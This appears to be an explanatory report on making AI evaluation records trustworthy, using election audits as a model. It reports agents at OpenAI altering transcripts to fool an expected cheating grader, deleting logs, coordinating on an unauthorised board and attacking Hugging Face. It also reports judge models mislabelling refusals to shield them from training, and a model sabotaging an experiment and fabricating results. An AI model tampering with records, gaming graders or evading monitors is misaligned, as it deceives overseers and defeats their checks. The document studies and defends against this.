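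*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their two main sources were about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission in shared software. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board.

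### Altered and missing entries

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, show clear signs of alteration. As far as the investigators found, these were all small tests of whether an alteration would work. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) describes the alterations as easy to notice. But the investigators used a model to search for them, and it missed several they knew about, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher.

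Many more agents, at least 20%, wrote about wanting to tamper. The share was about 50% under a looser definition that included other ways of interfering with the scoring. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool an automated grader. They had read the paper that describes the test and concluded that a grader would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted answers obtained by cheating and received full marks.

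Some agents also tried to remove entries they had already made by editing the log files they could access, but a different logging mechanism produced the transcripts. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in the real transcript. The false entries they found had entered the transcript as the software was writing it, so a hash chain would not have exposed them.

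Gaps were more common than alterations. Most transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because a restart of an agent's environment could erase the record of its latest actions. The investigators estimate that restarts erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. One agent noted in its reasoning that it saw messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. An unknown number of other transcripts stopped too early.

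The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent saw the current time, such as in a command's output. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. The known times came from tool output, which some agents had falsified, so the investigators needed a check from outside the transcripts. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

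### Tracing messages to transcripts

The investigators used the message board to test whether they had all the relevant transcripts. Different software had stored the board and the transcripts, and every message on the board had to come from some agent. The investigators drew 100 messages at random, excluding files, and had a model search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
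|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent, but its transcript ended before the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a restart had erased that period | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for unknown reasons | 1 |
| Found an agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
| Found no agent | 1 |

These numbers add up to 101. In their text, the investigators count six messages in the four middle rows instead of seven, but the difference is too small to affect their conclusions. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured "a bit over 90%" of it.

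Both figures are somewhat uncertain because they come from a sample of 100. Finding 93 actions is consistent with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The claim about the agents has somewhat firmer support. If the agents in the set had written only 95% of the messages, there would have been less than a 4% chance of finding at most one message from anyone else in a random sample of 100.

The test can't detect agents that never used this board. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for the board's name, and the investigators then drew their sample from the same board. An agent that communicated only through another channel could be missing from both the transcripts and the sample. The investigators' scans of the transcripts suggest that other channels carried a small minority of the messages.

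Agents might also have changed the board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, after agents had gained administrator access to a cluster that ran the software. In the transcripts, the investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages but never saw them succeed. They think agents are unlikely to have changed the board in ways that mattered, but they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

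### Who chose the evidence

The investigators could request data but couldn't retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. On their first visit, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked. OpenAI had picked these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for keywords related to the steps of the intrusion, so they can't show how common the misconduct was.

On their second visit, the investigators measured how much this selection left out. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI later traced six. It repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts from the search for the board's name, some of which they already had.

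The larger set changed the investigators' findings. They didn't discover until the third visit that agents had successfully altered transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It limited the scope to June 26 through July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May and their later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, none of them about whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, and it allowed 30 of the more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the private version. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

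The investigators took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some judgment calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

OpenAI attested that it had given the investigators unredacted transcripts, and they noticed no sign of redaction. Unlike financial auditors who confirm a company's figures with its bank, they couldn't collect the evidence directly. The tracing test partly made up for this by letting them estimate what was missing without relying on OpenAI's description of its own search.

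### Relying on a related model

Three investigators couldn't read 1,300 very long transcripts in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. Nearly all the others were instances of an unreleased research model that the investigators couldn't query.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It overlooked a large amount of data when making a draft chart, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second review, another instance suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, because the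 other agents had approved the change.

The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident they would have detected one. The model had cooperated with other agents in activity it knew to be out of bounds, and the investigators feared that reading about this might encourage more of it. They spot-checked the work, but the model had selected most of the excerpts they read. Random excerpts would have been a better test of what the model had overlooked.

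Experiments with Anthropic's Claude models give some reason to take this worry seriously. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, for example because following it would have helped with mass surveillance. Judge models had to classify whether Claude had followed the instruction, and the correct answer was always no.

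In the main version, Lynch and colleagues told the judges that developers would use transcripts labelled "non-compliant" to train future models out of such refusals. Five Claude models then gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of calls. In their written reasoning, they often acknowledged the refusal and gave the effect on training as the reason for the label. When the researchers reversed the stated consequence, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74% to 3%, and Claude Mythos Preview's from 86% to 17%. When they removed the sentence about consequences, Mythos Preview's error rate was still 28%.

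A stricter definition of compliance reduced the errors, and so did letting the judges decline. When the Claude judges could decline but had the original definition, they mostly declined, but several still gave wrong labels, in up to 27% of calls.

Judges from four other companies had much lower error rates in the main version, between 1% and 14%. This is weak evidence for using a judge from a different developer, because Lynch and colleagues chose cases that Claude models often treat as morally important and didn't look as hard for cases that would sway the other judges. Their results are also not direct evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol.

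A random-sample audit can catch this kind of error because the judge changes only its verdict, not the transcript. In a related test, Claude Opus 4.6 accurately described a refusal and then labelled it as compliance. An expert who read the transcript would have disagreed with the label.

### Confidence, doubts and OpenAI's own account

The investigators doubt that they missed large-scale tampering. The alterations they found were crude, and an agent would have needed much better methods to erase all the evidence. If agents had used such methods, the investigators would expect to have also found some attempts of intermediate skill. They also saw no messages in which agents reported erasing all the evidence, although they didn't search thoroughly for them.

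The agents' reasoning provides further support. A search for agents planning to disguise their reasoning found none, and agents that falsified an entry often wrote openly about doing so. Investigators could therefore use the reasoning as a second account of the run. That account would be unreliable if an agent expected someone to read its reasoning and chose its words accordingly.

The gaps in the recorded activity weaken the argument from intermediate cases. The investigators found weak evidence that the agents' own experiments had caused some of the restarts. If so, the gaps may be concentrated in the periods when agents were trying to tamper. The investigators accept that sufficiently ambitious tampering might not be detectable from the transcripts, and they say they can't rule it out.

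How much these gaps matter depends on the finding. The investigators estimate that about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a few missing hours or falsified tests would barely change that number. Their finding that no agent rewrote earlier entries is much less secure, since a single hidden rewrite would make it false.

OpenAI (2026) announced in July that the outside assessment would inform its technical report. In that report, OpenAI describes attempts by the models to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators.

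Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different log, but Wijk and colleagues guess that a grader checking for cheating would have used transcripts like theirs. They didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. An independent ledger of the commands that actually ran could have settled the question.

### Cheating on a task and tampering with its record

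Evaluators have much more evidence that AI systems cheat on tasks than that they falsify records of their actions. CAISI, part of the standards agency NIST, divides cheating into solution contamination, in which a system finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a flaw in the scoring. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found successful solution contamination in at least 0.1% of logs and successful grader gaming in at least 0.2%. NIST explains that a solution can count as cheating even if the model didn't know it was breaking a rule.

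An AI system can cheat without altering the record. When GPT-5 looked up a published answer to a Cybench challenge, the transcript showed the search, and CAISI could discount the result. CAISI's reviewer models work from transcripts, so they can't detect cheating that doesn't appear there. Investigators therefore can't use CAISI's cheating rates to estimate how often systems tamper with records.

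The agents in OpenAI's test tried to alter their transcripts because they expected a grader to look for cheating there. CAISI sensibly recommends that evaluators review transcripts, but a system that expects this review has a reason to falsify them. Evaluators who review transcripts therefore also need to protect them.

Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would falsify other people's records. In a simulated company, a founder asked an AI agent to help conceal a payment to himself. The researchers ran the scenario 20 times with each of 13 models and counted the runs in which the agent created or changed a company record in a way that could hide evidence. This happened in 119 of the 260 runs. DeepSeek V4 did it in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Opus 4.8 in one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

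These agents were following a user's request, and the records weren't accounts of the agents' own behaviour. Another scenario is closer to the problem in AI evaluations. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to a training experiment and secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In one variant, it also fabricated the measurements that the research team expected to see. Eleven other models covertly intervened in only one of their 220 combined runs.

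These were all simulations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues also searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and refined them against particular models. The results show that current models can falsify records, but not how often they do so in ordinary use or how developers fairly compare.

### The safeguards in OpenAI's case, and how far it generalises

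OpenAI's most useful safeguard was a logging mechanism that, as far as anyone found, kept the agents from rewriting earlier entries. The investigators also used records that nobody had designed for the purpose, such as the message board and the agents' unguarded reasoning. Hugging Face had its own evidence, which OpenAI didn't control. It reported cutting off the agents on July 13, which matches the transcripts. OpenAI also found that the agents' files contained credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response to the break-in.

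The investigators' main sources didn't include a separate log of the commands that ran, and the transcripts didn't reliably survive restarts. The investigators used messages from the board to check for missing transcripts, which is a weaker test than comparing the transcripts with an outside count of every run.

No one noticed the tampering as it happened, either. OpenAI had mostly monitored its models' reasoning when staff used them for coding, and had watched research runs less closely. It has since extended the monitoring to training and evaluations, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The new monitors examine reasoning and tool actions, so they still need an accurate record of both.

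OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. The figures support the part about impossible tasks. The test included 198 tasks (22% of 898) that no model had ever solved, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents also worked for days, and OpenAI had turned off safeguards to measure what the models could do.

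The 7% is therefore a poor estimate of how often AI systems alter their records in other evaluations. It also isn't the rate for this evaluation, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the investigators examined only those connected with the board or the attack.

Several of the conditions are common, though. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in half the tasks of one customer-service benchmark. NIST cites an experiment in which researchers made common benchmarks impossible to solve honestly, and some leading models cheated in most cases. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could reduce its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test by a factor of more than 100. That is reassuring about the products, but evaluators often remove such protections to find out what a model can do.

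Even a rate of about 7%, as in this case, could be too high for an auditor. In an evaluation with 10,000 records, that would be about 700 altered records. In the earlier example, 401 well-chosen alterations were enough to hide a false claim from experts who read everything.

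## Checking the records before the audit, and what to do if they fail

The investigators of OpenAI's incident were still learning how complete their transcripts were on their third visit. Election auditors should find out how complete their records are before they rely on a sample. In a compliance audit, as Appel and Stark define it, they assess whether an accurate count of the paper trail would show who really won. AI evaluators could assess run records in a similar way, but they would have to decide what to check and what to do if the records fail.

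### No trustworthy trail, no result

Benaloh and colleagues make the compliance audit one part of a "resilient canvass framework", a canvass being the whole official process of counting and checking votes. The framework requires a voting system whose software errors leave a trail and can be corrected without a new election. The compliance audit then establishes whether officials protected that trail, and a risk-limiting audit looks for errors in the count. With a 5% risk limit, the framework is resilient with a probability of 95%, meaning that either the outcome it gives is correct or something happened that had less than a 5% chance of happening. This leaves out the chance that the compliance audit approves a bad trail. If the trail fails the compliance audit, the framework gives no outcome, and Benaloh and colleagues want officials to run the election again.

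Stark and the computer scientist David Wagner introduced the related idea of evidence-based elections, in which officials must both find the winner and give the public convincing evidence that they did. This puts the burden of proof on the officials, which the law often doesn't do. As Benaloh and colleagues understand the law, a full hand count in many American states settles the legal outcome even if everyone knows the ballots were compromised, so a compliance audit has no legal effect there.

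The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Post Election Tabulation Audit Guide* (2024) uses "compliance audit" in a weaker sense, to mean a check of whether people followed the required regulations, guidelines and policies. Officials can pass such an audit and still lose track of ballots if the rules are lax.

### Georgia's hand count in 2020

Georgia's 2020 presidential election shows what can go wrong when officials audit ballots without first checking the paper trail. Officials counted the votes statewide by hand, and the Secretary of State called this a "100 percent risk-limiting audit" that proved the machines accurate. In *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, Stark (2024) found no evidence of widespread fraud, but he argues that the records were too poor to show who won. During the audit, officials did not compare the number of ballots with the number of voters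 or confirm that they had uploaded every memory card exactly once. The first machine count included some ballots in Fulton County at least twice, and the machine recount included some at least three times. In one precinct, Donald Trump's election-day votes came to 193 in the first count, 162 in the recount and 243 in the hand count.

Some of the audit's own results also went missing. The Secretary of State's website had images of 1,927 sheets on which Fulton County's counting teams had written their tallies, but the spreadsheet of results had only 1,916 rows for the county. Stark identified 11 missing sheets with more than 3,900 votes on them, in a state that Joe Biden won by fewer than 12,000. Biden led on those sheets, so restoring them would not have changed the winner. Anyone who compared the number of images with the number of rows would have noticed that sheets were missing.

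Bernhard, in *Risk-limiting Audits*, views the same audit more favourably. Georgia's Republican Secretary of State repeatedly cited the audit when he defended a Democratic victory, and Bernhard sees real value in giving officials that confidence. Bernhard wrote the paper at VotingWorks, which Georgia had hired to run the audit. But the audit justifies that confidence only to the extent that the ballots were properly accounted for, and Stark objects that there was hardly any such accounting.

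### A checklist for AI evaluations

Appel and Stark sort the checks in a compliance audit into four groups, and each has a counterpart in AI.

The first check is ballot accounting. The number of ballots officials send to a polling place should equal the total that come back voted, spoiled and unused. For an AI evaluation, every run that started should be recorded as a counted run, a crash, an abandoned run or a trial run.

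The next step is to check eligibility. Election officials check the signatures on postal ballots and whether each voter received the right version of the ballot. Similarly, evaluators need to check that each run used a task that belonged in the evaluation and the model version named in the claim, since developers might have switched to a newer version halfway through.

To check custody, officials examine the seals and logs, and whether at least two staff members stayed with any ballots that were neither locked up nor under surveillance. The equivalent for an AI evaluation is a list of who could write to the records and when, covering programs as well as people, and especially the system being evaluated.

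The last group covers equipment logs, voters' complaints and problems that poll workers noticed. The equivalents for evaluators are error logs, alerts and staff reports. Evaluators may also find complaints in the run records, such as the OpenAI agent's remark about messages it didn't remember sending.

Together with the tools from earlier sections, this gives the following list.

| Check | Evidence needed | What counts as failure |
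|---|---|---|
| Run counts: every start has an explanation | A launch log from whoever hosts the sandboxes, and the developers' list of counted, crashed, abandoned and trial runs | The lists differ and nobody can explain the difference |
| Run counts: every counted run has its own record | The manifest and a hash of each record | A record is missing, or two runs share one |
| Eligibility: the right tasks ran | A task list published before the first run, and a hash of each task as the system received it | A task was not on the list, or someone dropped it after seeing the result |
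| Eligibility: the right system ran | The model's hash or the provider's version label, with the settings, prompts and tools for each run | The version or settings changed along the way, or nobody recorded them |
| Custody: nobody could rewrite records unnoticed | Every person and program with write access, with dates, and a log of changes that someone else keeps | The evaluated system, or one person alone, could have changed both the run records and the ledger |
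| Custody: the records match other evidence | The published Merkle root and the independent ledger | A record doesn't match, or there is no ledger |
| Anomalies: someone followed up known problems | Error logs, alerts, restarts and staff reports | A gap has no explanation, or nobody investigated a report |
| Anomalies: the recording software works | Test runs with a script whose every action is known | The harness leaves out an action or invents one |

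As in elections, a check fails when the evidence for it is weak, even if nothing suggests misconduct. Some failures cast doubt on more records than others. If 12 of 10,000 records don't match their hashes, those 12 are doubtful, but all 10,000 are doubtful if the evaluated system had the storage administrator's password.

The auditors should decide whether the records are trustworthy before anyone draws the sample. Someone who already knows that 74 draws turned up no errors will find it easy to excuse a gap in the launch log. Much of the evidence about the records also has to be collected during the runs, because it's hard to reconstruct in December who had write access in June.

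### Faults in the audit's own software

The checklist covers the software that makes the records. Auditors also use software, and *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows how easily that software can produce a convincing but meaningless result.

The study tested whether benchmarks measure what they should. Its software altered each question and measured how the score changed. Rewording a question should make little difference, but on some benchmarks changing the question's substance should reverse the answer. The study applied this method to five safety benchmarks and two small open models, and found seven faults in its own programs.

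One fault was in the code that relabelled the answer options. It stored the new labels where the scoring program never read them, so on two of the benchmarks every "relabelled" question was identical to the original. A model would have looked perfectly steady under relabelling because the questions had not changed. When the same thing was measured in a different part of the code, only 0.2% and 1.8% of the questions appeared unchanged.

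Another fault made the software always mark the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer on a test of social stereotypes. A model that nearly always preferred the stereotype therefore scored 99%, which looked like excellent fairness.

Li and colleagues introduced the seventh fault while repairing the first. The new code searched for two particular words among the 50 the model was most likely to write next. On most questions neither word was there, so the software used a default answer, which made the measured effect of rewording exactly zero. They discovered this only when they looked at the model's raw probabilities.

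This case study covers only one set of programs, so it can't show how common such faults are. A sample audit works differently, but it could also fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a form sometimes doesn't save the expert's verdict, and the software fills the empty field with the judge's verdict. The audit would count those cases as agreements, and the claim could pass when it shouldn't. Auditors can test for this by putting a few wrong verdicts in a practice sample and checking whether the software reports every one.

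Li and colleagues also want auditors to publish a history of the faults they found. Each entry should give the wrong number a reader would have seen, how much the repair changed it, and a test that fails on the old code. Without this history, a reader can't tell whether an audit's faults were fixed or went unnoticed.

### Who checks the compliance auditors

Bernhard describes how someone could subvert a risk-limiting audit. An attacker on the network could send officials a false list of ballots to retrieve. Compromised audit software could falsely report a pass. A dishonest administrator could announce the wrong totals but supply the true cast-vote records. Every ballot would then match its record, and the audit would confirm the wrong winner.

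In an AI evaluation, developers could announce that the judge accepted 9,400 items when the committed verdicts contain only 8,700 acceptances. Experts auditing a sample might agree with every verdict they drew and still miss this error. The remedy is to publish the inputs so that anyone can add up the verdicts, derive the sample and repeat the calculation.

Bernhard considers the local officials who keep the ballots the greatest threat, since they can alter the paper. He relies on compliance audits to guard against them and assumes these audits are good enough, so his defences offer little help if the compliance auditor is careless or dishonest. In AI, the developer's own staff usually keep the records, and the developer may also be paying the auditor.

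Hiring a second auditor to check the first leaves the question of who checks the second. As a partial solution, Benaloh and colleagues want a canvass to be personally verifiable, meaning that one person could in practice observe enough to be convinced. A single observer with a right to watch still can't see enough of an audit that takes ten teams in separate offices four days. Most of the AI checklist is easier for one person to verify. Someone with a laptop can compare a launch log with a manifest and hash 10,000 records in an afternoon, provided the developer releases the data or gives that person access. Stark found Georgia's missing sheets because both the sheets and the spreadsheet were public.

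Custody is the hardest part to check, because auditors can't recompute a list of who had access to the records, and a list with one name missing looks complete. Auditors should at least get the list from whoever runs the storage system instead of the evaluation team. They can also test it, for instance by logging in with the evaluated system's credentials and trying to change a dummy record.

### When the records fail

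If a known number of records are damaged, auditors can often continue by counting each damaged record against the claim, as *Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* proposes for ballots. A second copy of the records may help even more. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk-limiting audit*, seven Florida counties copy their paper ballots the day after people vote, on machines independent of the election equipment.

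Evaluators can also narrow the claim. Suppose the evaluated system could write to the server that held one branch of 1,000 records, of which the judge had accepted 940. If all 940 are counted as wrong acceptances, the audit can't support the claim that at least 9,000 of the 10,000 records are acceptable, because that claim allows for at most 400. In the other branches, the judge accepted 8,460 of 9,000 records. The developers could claim instead that at least 8,100 of those 9,000 are acceptable. That claim is false only if the judge wrongly accepted at least 361 of them. If 74 draws from the 9,000 turned up no errors, they would support the claim with a 5% risk limit.

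The narrower claim keeps the 90% rate, but that rate may overstate the system's performance if the lost branch held the hardest tasks. A safer claim is that at least 81% of the full 10,000 are acceptable. If at least 8,100 of the 9,000 are acceptable, this holds whichever branch was lost, even if the system failed every task in it.

If the failure could affect any record, no statement about the whole evaluation is safe, so the evaluators should report no result and name the check that failed. Li and colleagues did something similar. They treated none of their ten combinations of model and benchmark as confirmed, and they reported four different reasons because an unvalidated scorer calls for different work from a test that doesn't apply.

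This rule lets anyone who can damage the records prevent the audit from producing a result. Bernhard notes that an attacker might want to force a full recount just to waste resources. Developers who expect a bad result have a stronger motive to lose a log, and an evaluated system might too. Evaluators can remove most of the benefit of damaging records by deciding in advance what follows from "no result". For example, if developers have to show that a system is safe before releasing it, a developer whose records failed hasn't met that requirement. Any system failures visible in the damaged records can still count against the system.

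### Running the evaluation again

Benaloh and colleagues' remedy of a new election is rarely practical. In Carteret County, North Carolina, a programming error in 2004 permanently lost more than 4,000 votes and cast doubt on a statewide contest. A new vote in such a case would be expensive, and some people would stay at home or change their minds. AI evaluations are much easier to repeat, because evaluators can restart a model with the same weights and, unlike a voter, it will have no memory of the first run. Some are also very cheap, such as Ning and colleagues' chemistry experiment, which cost about $54.

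The fault has to be fixed first, or the new records will be as bad as the old ones. Three other difficulties remain.

Re-running an evaluation because its records failed the check gives the system another chance to pass by luck. Suppose a system needs 9,000 successes on 10,000 tasks to pass, and has an 89.5% chance of doing acceptable work on each task, independently of the others. It will usually succeed on about 8,950, but in roughly 5% of evaluations it will reach 9,000. Across five evaluations, the chance that at least one reaches 9,000 is about 24%. A developer with a disappointing result could therefore gain from finding fault with its own records. To prevent this, someone other than the developer should decide whether to re-run, the new result should replace the old one whatever it is, and both should stay on the public record. If only one server failed, evaluators can repeat just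 the runs on that server, as long as the tasks there had nothing to do with the cause.

The model may also be unavailable for a re-run. Developers update and withdraw models, and some models, such as the research model in OpenAI's incident, are never available to outsiders. To keep a re-run possible, a developer has to preserve the weights, harness, settings and environment until the audit is over. An outside evaluator of a closed model needs the developer to promise this beforehand.

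Finally, the system may have already seen the test. Running a model doesn't change its weights, but an agent with lasting storage can leave notes for its successor, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board. Evaluators should wipe anything the first runs could have written to. If the developer has since trained the model further, or people have discussed the tasks online, the evaluators need new tasks. Using new tasks makes the rerun a new evaluation, and its result may differ because the tasks are harder or easier.

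Re-running an evaluation can help show what a system can do or tends to do, but not what it did on a particular occasion. Repeating OpenAI's test would not have shown which agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Answering that question required the original records.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's general logging rule, given in the European Commission's *Article 12*, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs are for identifying risks and substantial modifications, and for monitoring systems once they are on the market and how they operate in use.

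The rule doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Legislators postponed the rules in July 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were running late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

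Many systems may never come under the EU AI Act. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Act generally covers a high-risk system already on the market by the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares (*EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026) that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside it indefinitely.

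Even in force, these provisions would not amount to a compliance audit. The article's general requirements do not call for tamper-evident logs, a second party to write them, or a check that they are complete. These requirements also concern systems in use, not evaluations. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI work together, the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient even for the Act's own purposes, because many serious failures come from confusion about who was responsible for what.

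The duties already apply to general-purpose models, which include the models underlying chatbots. Providers have had to maintain technical documentation since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. Li and colleagues read the Act's article on the riskiest of these models as a demand for documented evaluation evidence, meaning reproducible records of what developers measured, how, and with what uncertainty. They read NIST's voluntary risk framework and a Chinese national standard the same way. But a duty to document an evaluation does not require anyone to check the underlying records. Benaloh and colleagues criticise a similar gap in American recount laws.

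### Cost, secrecy and privacy

Developers can object that all this is expensive. The recording itself adds little to the cost, since a ledger like the one Dai and colleagues built is a small program that barely slows the runs. Staff time costs more, especially for reviewing access and investigating anomalies, and large companies may have to reorganise systems that many teams share. Experience with elections is mildly encouraging. Appel and Stark report that some Colorado officials found risk-limiting audits easier than the less informative audits they replaced, though that concerns the sampling and not the compliance checks. Evaluators can also limit the cost by reserving the full procedure for results that someone will rely on, such as a claim that a system is safe to release.

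A more serious objection is that run records can reveal trade secrets, test questions and, in cybersecurity tests, working attacks. Bernhard and colleagues describe a similar conflict in elections, which have to convince the public of the result and keep ballots secret. A sample ballot from Tulsa, Oklahoma, had 18 contests and more than 589,000 possible combinations of choices. If officials published complete ballots, a vote buyer could tell a voter to mark an unusual combination and look for it afterwards. Benaloh and colleagues therefore publish the votes for each contest separately, use cryptographic commitments to hide which ballot each vote came from, and open the commitments only for ballots in the audit sample.

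Bernhard describes another method, in which officials publish every cast-vote record in encrypted form, along with a key that decrypts only the totals. Anyone can add up the encrypted votes and confirm the result without reading any individual vote. Developers could publish their judge's verdicts the same way and show the 74 sampled run records to experts who have agreed to keep them confidential. Protected hardware could keep even more information private.

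However, developers have to accept the risk that the experts will need to read all 10,000 records if they find an error among the 74. Benaloh and colleagues face the same problem with ballots and conclude that some loss of privacy is then unavoidable, because the public would have no reason to trust a full count done in private. A developer should agree to the full check before the draw, because otherwise the experts could find an error and be unable to finish the audit.

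Privacy matters most when the records come from ordinary use, since they may contain customers' emails or medical questions. Invented tasks mostly avoid this problem. For real tasks, the developer can commit to each part of a record separately, then withhold the personal parts of any record the experts draw. The experts would still see that the withheld parts exist. But a developer could hide a failure by calling it personal, so someone independent has to look at what it withheld. If nobody is allowed to look, the item counts as a wrong acceptance.
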